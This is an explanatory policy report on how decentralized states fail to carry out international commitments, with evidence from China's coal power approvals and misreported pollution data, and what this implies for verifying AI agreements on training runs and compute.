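# Implementation gaps in decentralized states and the verification of international AI commitments

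## Why a government may fail to carry out an agreement it has signed

States make international agreements through their central governments, which sign them and answer for them to the other parties. In the European Union, the Union's institutions fill that role. An agreement usually limits activities that the central government does not carry out itself. An environment ministry promises to cut emissions from power stations it does not run, and a foreign ministry signs an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) although companies and research institutes train the AI models. They often do so on sites that a city or province approved and under rules that local officials enforce. Other states deal only with the central government, so they can rely on its promise only as far as it can make these companies, institutes and officials comply.

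The *implementation gap* is the difference between what a central government has committed to and what its local governments and companies do. Local government here means any authority below the centre, such as a province, a city, a state in a federation or, within the EU, a member state. A *decentralized state* is one where local governments decide or enforce much of what the centre has promised. For another government judging whether a promise will hold, how power is divided in practice matters more than how the constitution divides it. The constitutions of the United States and Germany divide power between the centre and the states. China's does not, since Beijing can in principle overrule any province, but in practice provinces and cities there issue many of the permits, pay many of the inspectors and compile many of the figures.

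*Verification* is any process by which the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Foreign inspectors may visit a facility, or they may check the work of the national regulator that does. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of verification as giving countries confidence that others are upholding a shared commitment, which makes them readier to pursue it themselves. The most obvious target is a government that cheats and hides it. But a government with weak control over its provinces and companies may not know about a breach either, in which case inspectors would be informing that government as well as the foreign parties that sent them.

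### What an AI agreement might restrict

An agreement on AI could cap the size of training runs, the weeks- or months-long computations that produce a model, or require governments to announce large ones. It could forbid labs, the companies and institutes that train the most capable models, to release a model before someone has tested it for dangerous abilities. It could also require owners to register their compute (specialized chips and the processing power they provide), so that nobody could train a large model on machines unknown to any authority. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of the most advanced models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported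 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

A cap on training runs concerns a small number of labs, while a compute register depends on every operator of a large data centre and on the local governments that find the operators land and electricity. Some of the machines a lab uses may be abroad, because it can rent processing power there. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that promised to limit its labs' training runs would also have to track the computing power they rent abroad.

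### The principal–agent problem

Economists would call the relation between a capital and its provinces a *principal–agent problem*, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different aims and knows more about what is going on.

A provincial official can end up breaking an international agreement without opposing it or even having read it. Suppose a central government tells its provinces to stop approving data centres that have not registered their chips, but has long promoted provincial officials who bring in growth and investment. A company then offers to build a large unregistered site in one province. If the official who runs the province approves it, the investment figures go up this year and the people who decide on promotions see them. If the official refuses, the company goes to the next province, and the central government may never learn of the refusal.

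The central government also gets most of its information about a province from the province itself. This *self-reported data* comes from the plants, companies or local governments whose conduct is in question, and they have the most reason to distort it. The central government could promote officials for compliance instead of growth, but if it judges compliance by the province's own reports, officials can earn promotion by changing the reports. *Independent measurement* avoids this problem by using sources the province does not control, such as satellites or air samples.

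A long chain of implementation makes an agreement harder to carry out, even if nobody in the chain refuses an instruction. An instruction may pass from a ministry to a province, then to a city, a company and finally the company's engineers. If nine-tenths of it survives each of these four steps, about two-thirds is carried out (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66).

Promotion incentives are only one version of the problem. A governor in a federal democracy answers to local voters, who may care more about jobs than about a treaty, and the central government cannot promote or dismiss the governor. An EU member state's government is in much the same position towards Brussels. A private lab answers to its investors. The central government may also sometimes not mind the result, because local growth pays for things it wants and ignorance of a breach can be convenient. The principal–agent problem therefore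 explains how a government acting in good faith could fail to carry out an agreement, but it does not establish that a particular government was acting in good faith.

### Involuntary defection

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) analyzed how this kind of weakness affects bargaining between states. He described a leader negotiating at two tables at once. At the international table (Level I), the leader bargains with foreign governments. At the domestic table (Level II), the leader must win the consent of the legislators, agencies and interest groups whose support the deal needs. The leader's *win-set* is the set of all international agreements that could gain that consent. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, and the smaller the win-sets, the greater the risk that one side signs something it cannot deliver.

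Putnam distinguished *voluntary defection*, in which a government could keep an agreement but breaks it because it gains by doing so, from *involuntary defection*, in which a government wants to keep the agreement but cannot secure compliance at home. The usual argument for why states cooperate without a world authority to enforce agreements is that states that expect to deal with each other again avoid cheating so as not to lose later deals. This argument covers only voluntary defection, since concern for its reputation does not give a government the means to comply. Putnam's example of involuntary defection is the attempt at Western economic coordination in 1985–87. The Germans held back because they feared that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to cut the US budget deficit, whatever the president intended.

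Most of Putnam's cases fail early, at the point of political approval. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, US negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress declined to ratify the change. An implementation gap opens later and needs no vote. Putnam's concept of ratification can still cover it, because he defined the term as "any decision-process at Level II that is required to endorse or implement" an agreement, whether formally or informally. One of his examples is a debtor country whose labour unions withhold cooperation from an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. In this sense, a province that keeps approving forbidden plants has refused to ratify the agreement, without announcing it and perhaps years after the signing.

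Putnam notes in a footnote that if negotiators knew exactly what their own side would accept, they would never propose an agreement that was going to fail. Involuntary defection therefore depends on uncertainty about how much control the central government has. The principal–agent problem creates that uncertainty, because a central government that depends on provincial reports can overestimate its control and sign in good faith.

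The main case in the paper is a success. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Carter promised to free US oil prices by the end of 1980. Whether Carter could deliver was a major issue in the talks, since opponents in Congress had also blocked decontrol under Nixon and Ford. The Germans and Japanese nevertheless acted first, with no clause to protect them if Carter failed. In April 1979 he chose to lift the controls in stages by administrative action, and US prices reached world levels by October 1981, most of a year late. Carter had supporters inside the administration who wanted the policy anyway, and he had the legal authority to act without a new vote. A central government considering an AI agreement might look for promises it can likewise carry out on its own authority. For example, its own ministry can issue or refuse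 licences for chip exports, but the government would find it much harder to guarantee the conduct of every data centre in every province.

Other states often cannot tell whether a government broke an agreement deliberately or was unable to carry it out. Putnam pointed out that a clever negotiator may pass off a deliberate breach as an involuntary one, and that domestic weakness can help in bargaining, since a negotiator can reject a proposal by saying it would never be approved at home. A similar dispute has already arisen over AI, although there was no agreement to breach. In September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by *distillation*, or training on the models' output. The agencies added that the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore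 alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. Evidence of what the firms did does not establish what Beijing knew. States may also disagree about whether a government that failed unintentionally should be helped or punished.

### When a local actor complies

The economics of law enforcement offers a simple condition for when a province, plant or lab will obey a rule it would rather break. It complies when

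chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a company gains $10 million by breaking the rule and faces a penalty of $50 million if the authorities catch it. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million, which is less than the gain, so breaking the rule is profitable. With a 30 per cent chance, the expected penalty is $15 million, and the company does better to comply. The expected penalty equals the gain when the chance of detection is 20 per cent. The central government could also leave detection at 10 per cent and raise the penalty above $100 million, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and local officials may be reluctant to ruin a large employer.

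The condition assumes that detection leads to punishment, but in a decentralized state these are separate steps. If inspectors catch 30 per cent of violations but local authorities impose the penalty in only half of those cases, the company faces a 15 per cent chance of paying. The expected penalty falls to 7.5, and breaking the rule is profitable again. This matters for verification because foreign inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but the home state still controls the penalty. The local government, which often employs the inspectors, may also share in the gain through taxes and jobs. It then has a reason to keep both detection and punishment low.

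Two features of AI make violations harder to deter. First, a training run may be over in months, before inspectors have a second chance to notice it. By contrast, inspectors who have a 10 per cent chance each year of noticing an illegal factory have about a 27 per cent chance of noticing it within three years (1 − 0.9³), which is enough to deter with the numbers above. Second, a lab that expects to overtake its competitors may put the gain at 40 instead of 10, and the same penalty of 50 then deters it only if the chance of detection exceeds 80 per cent.

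Officials and managers do not actually make this calculation. They guess at the chance of detection, sometimes badly, and many obey rules out of habit or conviction. The condition is a more reliable guide to which factors raise or lower compliance than to how many people will comply.

### AI diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed mainly to talk about AI and to warn each other. The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026), and after a summit in Washington they announced a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while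 President Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, AsiaOne reports. On 10 November, a separate group of governments issued a diplomatic statement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. One of its four aims is that independent experts can check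 how developers manage risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

No binding international agreement yet provides for verification of labs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council in September to work towards it in steps. Roytburg describes a plan that begins with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then builds systems for governments to verify each other's commitments. Lim and Kok list private-sector involvement among the elements missing from the US–China alert system, although the labs would probably be the first to know of an incident. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain means to seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law. Britain could therefore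 make a commitment before it has a statute written to enforce it. In the most recent step, a domestic one, American labs agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, as Stan (2026) reported on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Other governments might one day rely on such audits, but the arrangement gives them no right to check anything.

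### Where the evidence comes from

No binding AI agreement yet provides for checks on labs, so nobody can count how often governments fail to carry one out. Failures to carry out environmental and industrial policy are better documented. Much of the evidence concerns China, which researchers have studied most, but federal democracies and the EU have also struggled to carry out their policies.

Approval records, such as the permits behind China's boom in coal power plants, give the date of each decision and the authority responsible. A researcher can compare them with the central government's policy at the time to see who departed from it, though a permit does not show whether the central government privately approved. Comparisons of official figures with independent measurements show the scale of misreporting, but seldom who was responsible. Air samples have also exposed emissions of gases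 that governments had promised to eliminate. These cases show what happened after the central government could no longer claim ignorance, but they are few and include only breaches that were detected.

Field trials can establish causes. If researchers change how inspectors are paid or assigned in some places but not others, a later difference in reporting is good evidence that the change worked, at least in that industry and region. Treaty texts, court cases and inspection regimes show what legal power a central government has over its provinces and private plants, and how often it has used that power. The record of AI companies and regulators is the most directly relevant evidence, but it is short, and much of it concerns voluntary promises, which a lab can drop more easily than a legal duty.

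## Approval records: coal power plants in China

Researchers have compiled the permits for China's coal power stations plant by plant. The records cover an unusually clear case of decentralization. In late 2014, the central government gave provinces the power to approve new coal plants. Over the next 17 months, officials approved about 240 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity, compared with 57 GW in the previous 17 months. A typical Chinese coal station has a capacity of about 1 GW.

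China did not need the plants. Its coal stations generated slightly less electricity in 2016 than in 2013, although their total capacity had grown from 796 to 946 GW (Shearer, Yu and Nace, *Tsunami Warning*, 2018). The extra plants also hindered the central government's decade-long effort to promote cleaner energy. In 2016 grid operators turned away about 17 per cent of the available wind power and 20 per cent of the available solar power.

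### Why every new plant paid

*Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?* (Ren, Branstetter et al., 2019) traces the boom to two rules that date from the power shortages of the 1980s. To attract investment, the government gave all coal plants roughly equal running hours each year and set electricity prices high enough for each plant to repay its loans and make a profit. In 2003 it moved to a single price per province, which rewarded plants for cutting costs, but coal power remained an almost risk-free business.

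Suppose a province needs an average of 50 GW from its coal plants and has 100 GW of capacity, so each plant runs at 50 per cent of capacity. A company then adds a 1 GW plant. Demand has not changed, so 101 GW of capacity now supplies the same 50 GW, and each plant runs at 49.5 per cent. The new plant sells an average of 0.495 GW at the official price, and the existing plants together sell 0.495 GW less. The province gets no extra electricity for its money, but the new plant is profitable because it has taken sales from the others, which economists call *business stealing*.

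In the model that Ren and colleagues build on these rules, a company keeps adding capacity until, for the last unit,

running rate × (electricity price − cost of generating) = cost of building + cost of getting approval.

The left side is what another unit of capacity earns, and the right side is what it costs. The running rate is the province's demand for coal power divided by its coal capacity, so it falls as more companies build. Investors paid little attention to this effect. Plants had averaged more than 5,000 operating hours a year from 1978 to 2013, and one coal plant's chief executive told the researchers that if his firm did not invest, others would.

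With prices and operating hours guaranteed, the main limit on investment was the burden of getting approval. Central approval sometimes took years, and on average it took about as long as building the plant. Handing approval to the provinces reduced that burden, so the model predicts more investment. It also predicts more investment when coal becomes cheaper and the official electricity price is slow to follow, which was happening at the same time.

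The central government therefore acted as a gatekeeper, though its decisions were not necessarily sound. In the model, it holds back investment by making approval slow and expensive. Ren and colleagues note that officials had often approved projects without transparent criteria for how much capacity the country needed.

### What happened when the provinces took over

On 31 October 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised list of investment projects that moved the approval of coal plants to provincial governments. Central agencies approved 85 per cent of new capacity between June and October 2014, 9 per cent in the next five months, and none between April and August 2015. Provincial approval took less than half as long as central approval on average.

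Provinces then gained authority over environmental approvals in March 2015. The environment ministry had earlier refused two plants in Shanxi, a heavily polluted coal province. According to Shearer and colleagues, Shanxi's environmental bureau approved both as soon as it had the power, then approved 21 similar plants in seven months.

To measure the effect of the handover, Ren and colleagues collected 313 project approvals from June 2013 to March 2016, covering every province except Tibet, and checked them against a separate Greenpeace list. The raw total rose about fourfold, but some of that rise could reflect cheaper coal, so the researchers controlled for profit margins, running hours, the season and lasting differences between provinces. With a simple linear model, they estimated an increase of 358 megawatts (MW) per province per month after the handover, compared with a level of about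 120 MW before it. A linear model suits these data badly, however, because four-fifths of the monthly provincial totals are zero. With a model designed for such data, the estimated approval rate is about three times its earlier level.

Every province gained the new power at once, so the study has no provinces without it for comparison. Provinces also cleared projects that had waited for years in Beijing, so some of the surge may have been a matter of timing. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the same researchers mention another incentive to hurry. In November 2015 the central government announced that plants built after March 2017 would have no guaranteed hours.

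The differences between provinces are better evidence that local interests mattered. Before the handover, the amount of coal a province mined had no detectable relation to how many coal plants it got. Afterwards, each additional million tons of monthly coal output was associated with about 15 MW more approved capacity per month. The average province mined about 10 million tons a month in 2015, so over 30 provinces and 12 months the effect was 15 × 10 × 30 × 12 = 54,000 MW, or 54 GW, about a quarter of the capacity approved that year.

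A new power station brings immediate construction spending and later buys coal from local mines, so mining provinces had the most to gain. Provincial leaders' promotion depended heavily on growth, and an official who approved too many plants might have moved to a higher post before the surplus became obvious. Cheaper coal may have strengthened the motive, since struggling mines needed customers, so the handover may not explain all of the 54 GW. Still, a change that affected all provinces equally could not explain why the mining provinces approved so much more.

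### Lawful approvals, unwanted results

Approving these plants did not in itself break any rule, because Beijing had given the provinces the power to decide. According to Shearer and colleagues, the central government meant to confine itself to policy guidelines and limits on total capacity. But its cap of 1,100 GW on the national coal fleet dates from November 2016, two years after it gave the provinces that power. The implementation gap in 2015 was therefore between what the central government wanted and what it had authorized the provinces to do. If it had promised other countries that it would restrict coal plants, it would have struggled to keep that promise even with every province obeying the law.

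Approval records show who decided and under which rules, but they are a weaker guide to how much capacity will be built. *Is China doubling down on its coal power bubble?* (Myllyvirta, Shen and Lammi, 2016) counted 210 projects totalling 169 GW that received at least one favourable environmental decision in 2015. Only 89 GW of this capacity had the final permit needed to start construction. A treaty that limited "approved" plants would have to specify which approval counts.

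Plants without permits may be missing from the records. In 2018 central environmental inspectors reported that Shandong Weiqiao, a corporate group whose coal plants power its aluminium smelters, had illegally built 45 coal units since 2013. The provincial government replied that 33 of them now had the required paperwork and could continue operating. Provinces had also granted permits retroactively to 15 GW of plants that had run illegally for years. A researcher who saw only the final permit would assume that such a plant had always been legal.

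### Beijing tries to regain control

The central government changed course in March 2016. Global Energy Monitor's *China's Restrictions on Development of Coal-Fired Power Capacity* lists the orders that followed. The planning agency told 13 provinces to stop approving coal plants until after 2017, and 15 provinces to delay plants that had approval but had not broken ground. The energy regulator introduced a "traffic light" system that rated 26 provinces red, which barred new projects there. The regulator cancelled 15 projects in September 2016, and in January 2017 it sent letters to 13 provinces naming more than 100 plants to suspend. A draft list in the summer of 2017 named 185 units (107 GW) to slow down or halt. After political negotiations, the final list in September named 151 units (93 GW).

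Most of the plants already had permits, so permit records could not be used to tell whether anyone was disobeying these orders. Shearer and colleagues at CoalSwarm, a research network that later became Global Energy Monitor, compared satellite photographs from before and after the order for each plant told to slow or stop construction. To judge the status of the other plants, they combined satellite images with permit data and news reports.

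By July 2018, the restrictions had covered 512 GW of planned or partly built plants. The researchers found that 107 GW was still under construction and 44 GW was moving through the stages before construction. Work on another 57 GW had stopped partway, but they expected the owners to finish it eventually. The remaining 304 GW, about 60 per cent of the total, no longer appeared to be moving forward. The researchers describe the restrictions as a disappointment, which is fair for plants already under construction, but stopping more than half of such a large programme is also evidence of considerable central power.

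The central government's own rules also allowed much of the construction that continued. Its traffic-light rules exempted plants that heated homes, plants in poor areas and plants that exported power to other provinces. Some 85 GW in red-light provinces went ahead under these exemptions.

The orders of September 2017 were harder to misunderstand because they named individual plants. Regulators told the owners of 57 GW to slow construction, and about half of that capacity showed little sign of slowing. They told the owners of another 35 GW to stop until they had resolved permit or regulatory violations. Satellite images showed that construction had resumed on 11 GW of this by July 2018. At the Shangluo station in Shaanxi, work continued immediately after the order. These 11 GW are the strongest evidence of disobedience, but Shearer and colleagues allow that some owners may have quietly obtained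 permission. Satellite images cannot show whether an official in Beijing approved the work.

Some penalties were too small to deter even a company that was certain to be caught. In Shandong, the provincial environmental authority rejected the Fengyuan power station in January 2017. Construction began anyway, and in August the project was fined 300,000 yuan, about $45,000. By April 2018, the plant appeared nearly complete, according to Global Energy Monitor. Shearer and colleagues cite a construction cost of about $800 per kilowatt for modern Chinese coal plants. At that rate, a 700 MW plant like Fengyuan would cost more than $500 million, over 10,000 times the fine.

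The central government had more success curbing new projects than those under way. Developers proposed only 2 GW of new capacity in the first half of 2018. The University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability (2020) estimated that central policies had cancelled or suspended about 159 GW since 2015. The coal fleet stood at 1,040 GW in 2019, below the 1,100 GW cap, though this may partly reflect how the government counted capacity. Shearer and colleagues found signs that companies had finished some plants in 2017 but that regulators had not let them connect to the grid. Unconnected plants did not yet count towards the cap.

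Meanwhile, Caixin Global's *China's Renewed Embrace of Coal Power Bucks Global Trend* (2019) reported on satellite photographs showing that construction had "quietly resumed" at a number of sites. By then the central government was loosening its own restrictions. Three provinces had a green light in 2016, compared with 15 provinces or parts of provinces in 2019 and 19 in 2020.

### The second boom

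In 2021 China pledged under the Paris climate agreement to "strictly control" new coal power. Permits then rose to four times their 2016–20 average. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research group that favours a rapid move to clean energy, counted 218 GW permitted in 2022 and 2023, compared with 233 GW in the first boom in 2014–15 (*China risks missing multiple climate commitments as coal power approvals continue*).

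The totals are close, but the circumstances were different. Boston University's *The Political Economy of Coal* attributes the surplus in the first boom to the transfer of approval power, not to worries about energy security. The second boom followed real shortages. In 2021 high coal prices led to blackouts and factory shutdowns in roughly 20 provinces, according to Changemakr's *China’s coal power rebounds as record clean energy goes to waste*. Drought then cut hydroelectric output. In TaiwanPlus' *Why China Is Rapidly Expanding Its Coal Power Capacity*, CREA analyst Qi Qin said many local governments responded by approving coal plants to reduce the risk of further shortages.

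Some evidence suggests that local interests again pushed approvals beyond what the country needed. CREA found that more than half of the projects permitted in 2023 were in regions that already had too much coal power. China as a whole had about 40 per cent more available generating capacity than its peak demand required, although about 15 per cent is enough in a well-run grid. But provinces share power poorly across their borders, so a provincial government that feared blackouts could not count on its neighbours' spare plants. Building a new plant might therefore make sense for a province even if it was wasteful for the country. The Center for Global Sustainability (2023) also noted that officials saw large coal projects as a way to revive local economies after the COVID restrictions.

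But the evidence of central consent is stronger. PowerChina, a state-owned construction company, confirmed a plan known as "three 80 GW", which aimed for 80 GW of new coal capacity each year from 2022 to 2024. Managers of state-owned companies spoke openly of a "policy window" for coal, and one such statement appeared on the website of the central agency that supervises these companies. *China to keep building coal plants through 2027, state planner says* reported that central guidelines allowed new plants through 2027 where a region needed them to meet peak demand or stabilize the grid. Most importantly, Beijing had shown in 2016 that it could suspend approvals across much of the country, but it ordered no comparable suspension in 2022 or 2023, when provinces issued permits at nearly the same pace as in the first boom.

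Central rules also continued to protect coal plants' income. From 2023 to 2025, they required generators to sign annual contracts for a volume equal to at least 80 per cent of their previous year's output. From 2026, every province must pay eligible plants at least 165 yuan a year per kilowatt of capacity for being available, or 165 million yuan for a 1 GW station. These rules are weaker than the old guarantees that Ren and colleagues modelled, but they also make it less risky to build a plant that the country may not need.

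The second boom was therefore not mainly a case of provinces defying the central government. *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026) also warns against reading it as "a single, coherent national decision". Provinces still approve the plants, and once a project has loans, equipment orders and local backing, it tends to continue after national priorities change. The central government may have wanted more coal capacity as insurance, and the provinces may have supplied more than it needed.

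The words "strictly control" in the pledge set no numerical limit, so no total of permits can prove a breach. The two booms would have looked almost the same to another government in the permit data, although the central government soon tried to reverse the provinces' approvals in the first and largely went along with them in the second. Judging the central government's good faith would require evidence of what it ordered, paid for and tolerated.

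### Permits and construction up to 2026

Permits have since fallen sharply, but construction has been slower to respond. The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from CREA, and the 2024 construction figure comes from Carbon Brief's *China’s construction of new coal-power plants ‘reached 10-year high’ in 2024*. The 2025 figures come from *Built to peak* (Qin, Shearer and Schaepe, 2026), and the 2026 figures come from Qin and Shearer.

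| Period | Permitted (GW) | Construction started (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 104 | 54 |
| 2023 | 114 | 70 |
| 2024 | more than 45 | 94.5 |
| 2025 | 45 | 83 |
| January–June 2026 | 8.6 | 25.4 |

Construction starts peaked a year after permits did. At the end of 2023, companies had not started building 128 GW of the capacity permitted in 2022 and 2023. Some held "construction start ceremonies" without pouring any concrete. CREA suggests that they may have hoped to protect their permits against a later review like the one in 2016.

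Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 30 April 2026* (2026) reported that the central government published a policy document on 22 April 2026 urging local governments to "strictly control fossil-fuel consumption". The document also called for "reasonable" control of coal power capacity. Qin and Shearer think closer scrutiny has begun to reduce approvals. The document cannot explain the whole decline, since permits had already reached a four-year low in 2025. *Chinese firms speed up plans to build new coal power plants* reported that officials had approved only 3 GW of the 51 GW that companies proposed in the first quarter of 2026, before the document was published.

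Companies and local governments still want to build coal plants. Developers proposed or revived about 90 GW of projects in the first half of 2026, a quarter more than a year earlier and about ten times the capacity that officials permitted. Provinces still hold the approval power they gained in 2014, so the fall in permits suggests that Beijing can restrain them through national planning without taking that power back. Poorer prospects for coal may also have contributed to the fall, since the average plant ran for fewer hours in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of any year since 2021.

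Tighter approvals do little about plants that already have permits. In the first half of 2026, companies brought 30 GW of new coal capacity into operation, the most in any first half since 2016, and retired 2.7 GW. Most of the new plants were approved in 2022–23. Another 204 GW was under construction at the end of June, and 70 GW more had permits but was not yet being built. If provinces competing for data centres approved them in a similar rush, a central government that later signed an AI agreement could face the same problem with data centres that already had permits.

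## Official figures checked against independent measurement

Permits record what officials allowed, but most agreements limit what plants and companies do, such as how much coal they burn or how much computing power they use. Most figures on this activity are self-reported. Researchers test them mainly by checking whether totals that should match do match, looking for patterns that honest measurement would be unlikely to produce, and comparing the figures with independent measurements.

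### Totals that do not match

China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes an energy table for the whole country and one for each province. Both cover the same factories and power stations, so the provincial tables should add up to the national one. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012) converted both sets of tables into carbon dioxide emissions for 1997 to 2010. They assumed that a tonne of a given fuel releases the same amount of carbon dioxide in every province, so any large difference had to come from the energy statistics.

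In 1997 the emissions totals implied by the national and provincial tables differed by about 1 per cent. In 2010 the national table implied emissions of 7,693 million tonnes and the provincial tables 9,084 million, a gap of 18 per cent. The difference was about as large as Japan's annual emissions.

Coal accounted for 71 per cent of the gap. The statistics bureau attributed the gap to its offices using different factors to convert fuels into a common unit of energy. But raw coal measured in tonnes needs no conversion, and the provinces reported using 3,910 million tonnes in 2010, compared with 3,163 million in the national table.

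Much of this could be honest error. Small firms produced 31 per cent of China's coal in 2009, and most small enterprises had neither the records nor the trained staff to report their energy use. Some mines that the government had ordered to close had reopened or moved, so their coal could appear in a buyer's records but not in any production figures. In 2009 the provinces' recorded use of raw coal exceeded their recorded supply by 522 million tonnes. Coal washing, which removes rock and dirt, made up 37 per cent of the difference in coal use in 2010. If a washing plant and the factory that bought its coal both reported the same tonne as consumed, the provincial total would include it twice.

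Guan and colleagues also describe political pressure both to overstate and to understate energy use. Provinces that exaggerated their economic growth had reason to exaggerate their energy use to match, and provincial output figures for 2010 added up to 9 per cent more than the national figure. But the central government's target of improving energy efficiency by 20 per cent gave officials a reason to report less coal. Earlier satellite evidence pointed to under-reporting.

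The gap therefore proves that at least one total was wrong, but not which one. The true figure could have been higher than both. If China had promised other countries to keep its 2010 emissions below 8,000 million tonnes, whether it kept that promise would have depended on which set of its own official statistics was used.

### Too many days just below the limit

In the 2000s China's central government graded city officials partly on the number of "blue-sky days", days when a city's air pollution index was about 100 or lower on a scale of 0 to 500. From 2006 to 2010, a city could earn full marks for air quality if at least 85 per cent of its days qualified. Cities supplied the readings themselves because the central government had not yet automated the reporting. Officials could therefore improve their city's grade by reporting a reading slightly above 100 as slightly below it.

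Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of this in ten years of daily data from 113 cities. They obtained confidential figures for the concentration of each pollutant, from which the cities calculated the index. Weather and large numbers of separate polluters affect a city's air, so officials cannot control it exactly. Over ten years, honest readings should be about as common immediately above the threshold as immediately below it. The researchers compared the two with

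θ = ln(frequency just above) − ln(frequency just below).

Unmanipulated data should give a θ near zero. If 3 per cent of days fell in a narrow band below the threshold and 2 per cent in an equally narrow band above it, θ would be ln(0.02) − ln(0.03) ≈ −0.41. The full test follows the trend on each side up to the threshold, so an ordinary slope in the data does not count as a break. The researchers flagged a city if θ was too far below zero for chance to be a likely explanation.

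The researchers flagged 61 cities, or 55 per cent of those tested, for their readings of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across. Chance alone would have produced five or six. PM10 was the main pollutant on 74 per cent of the days that missed the standard. They found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day met the standard, so officials had little reason to alter those readings. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the flagged cities, but Shanghai was not.

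Some cities temporarily closed factories to reach their targets. Closures reduce pollution and could produce many days on the good side of the threshold, but nobody can time them precisely enough to stop pollution exactly there. A sharp break at the threshold is therefore hard to explain without selective reporting. The rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 readings for a daily average, so a city could discard its worst hours and blame faulty equipment without inventing any numbers.

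The test would also miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because this shifts all the figures without creating a break. The test does not measure how many days' readings a city altered. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) used a different method in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* and estimated that manipulation produced between 4 and 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year.

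### Chimney readings compared with satellite data

China's coal power plants had until 1 July 2014 to meet new limits on sulphur dioxide. In most of the country the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. In 47 heavily polluted or populous cities, which the government called key regions, it fell to 50. Many plants already had to publish hourly readings from instruments in their chimneys.

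Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared these readings with data from a NASA satellite instrument that measures sulphur dioxide in the atmosphere. Because the satellite cannot separate one plant's emissions from its neighbours', they focused on 35 relatively isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the power-plant capacity within 35 kilometres of it. They estimated how much sulphur dioxide levels changed after the deadline, allowing for the season, the weather and differences between plants.

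| Location of plants | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | none |
| Other regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |

The study reports these changes in logarithms, so its figure of 51 per cent for the plants' readings in key regions means an ordinary fall of about 40 per cent. Outside the key regions, satellite data showed much of the same improvement, and the two sources agreed almost exactly for plants with at least 70 per cent of the nearby capacity.

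If the satellite readings in the key regions had followed the plants' readings as closely as they did elsewhere, they would have fallen by about 28 per cent. The estimated change was zero, but the margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 18 per cent. The discrepancy is large, but it rests on only 190 monthly observations, probably from fewer than ten plants. The plants came from four provinces, so the result is a weak guide to the whole country.

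Other sources of sulphur dioxide might have hidden a real improvement. The researchers found no significant increase in the published readings of nearby factories, though these were self-reported too. Power plants may also have moved production to boilers without monitors. In that case, every published reading could have been correct while a plant's total emissions stayed the same.

Some of the plants' records look suspicious. After gaps in the data averaging 19 days, plants in key regions reported much better compliance than before. Penalties for falsifying data had also been lower than penalties for exceeding the limit, so a plant that could not afford to clean up risked a smaller penalty by falsifying its data. But many plants reported exceeding the limit. In key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit fell from 100 per cent to about 50 per cent after the deadline. Karplus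 and colleagues conclude that manipulation was plausible where the limits were strictest, but far from universal.

### Pollution on days without monitoring

Local governments in the United States have similar incentives. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets air quality standards, but state and local agencies run most of the monitors used to check whether an area meets them. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories, and its state can lose federal highway money.

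To save money, the EPA lets many sites measure particles only once every six days, on dates that it publishes a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution around 1,193 such sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

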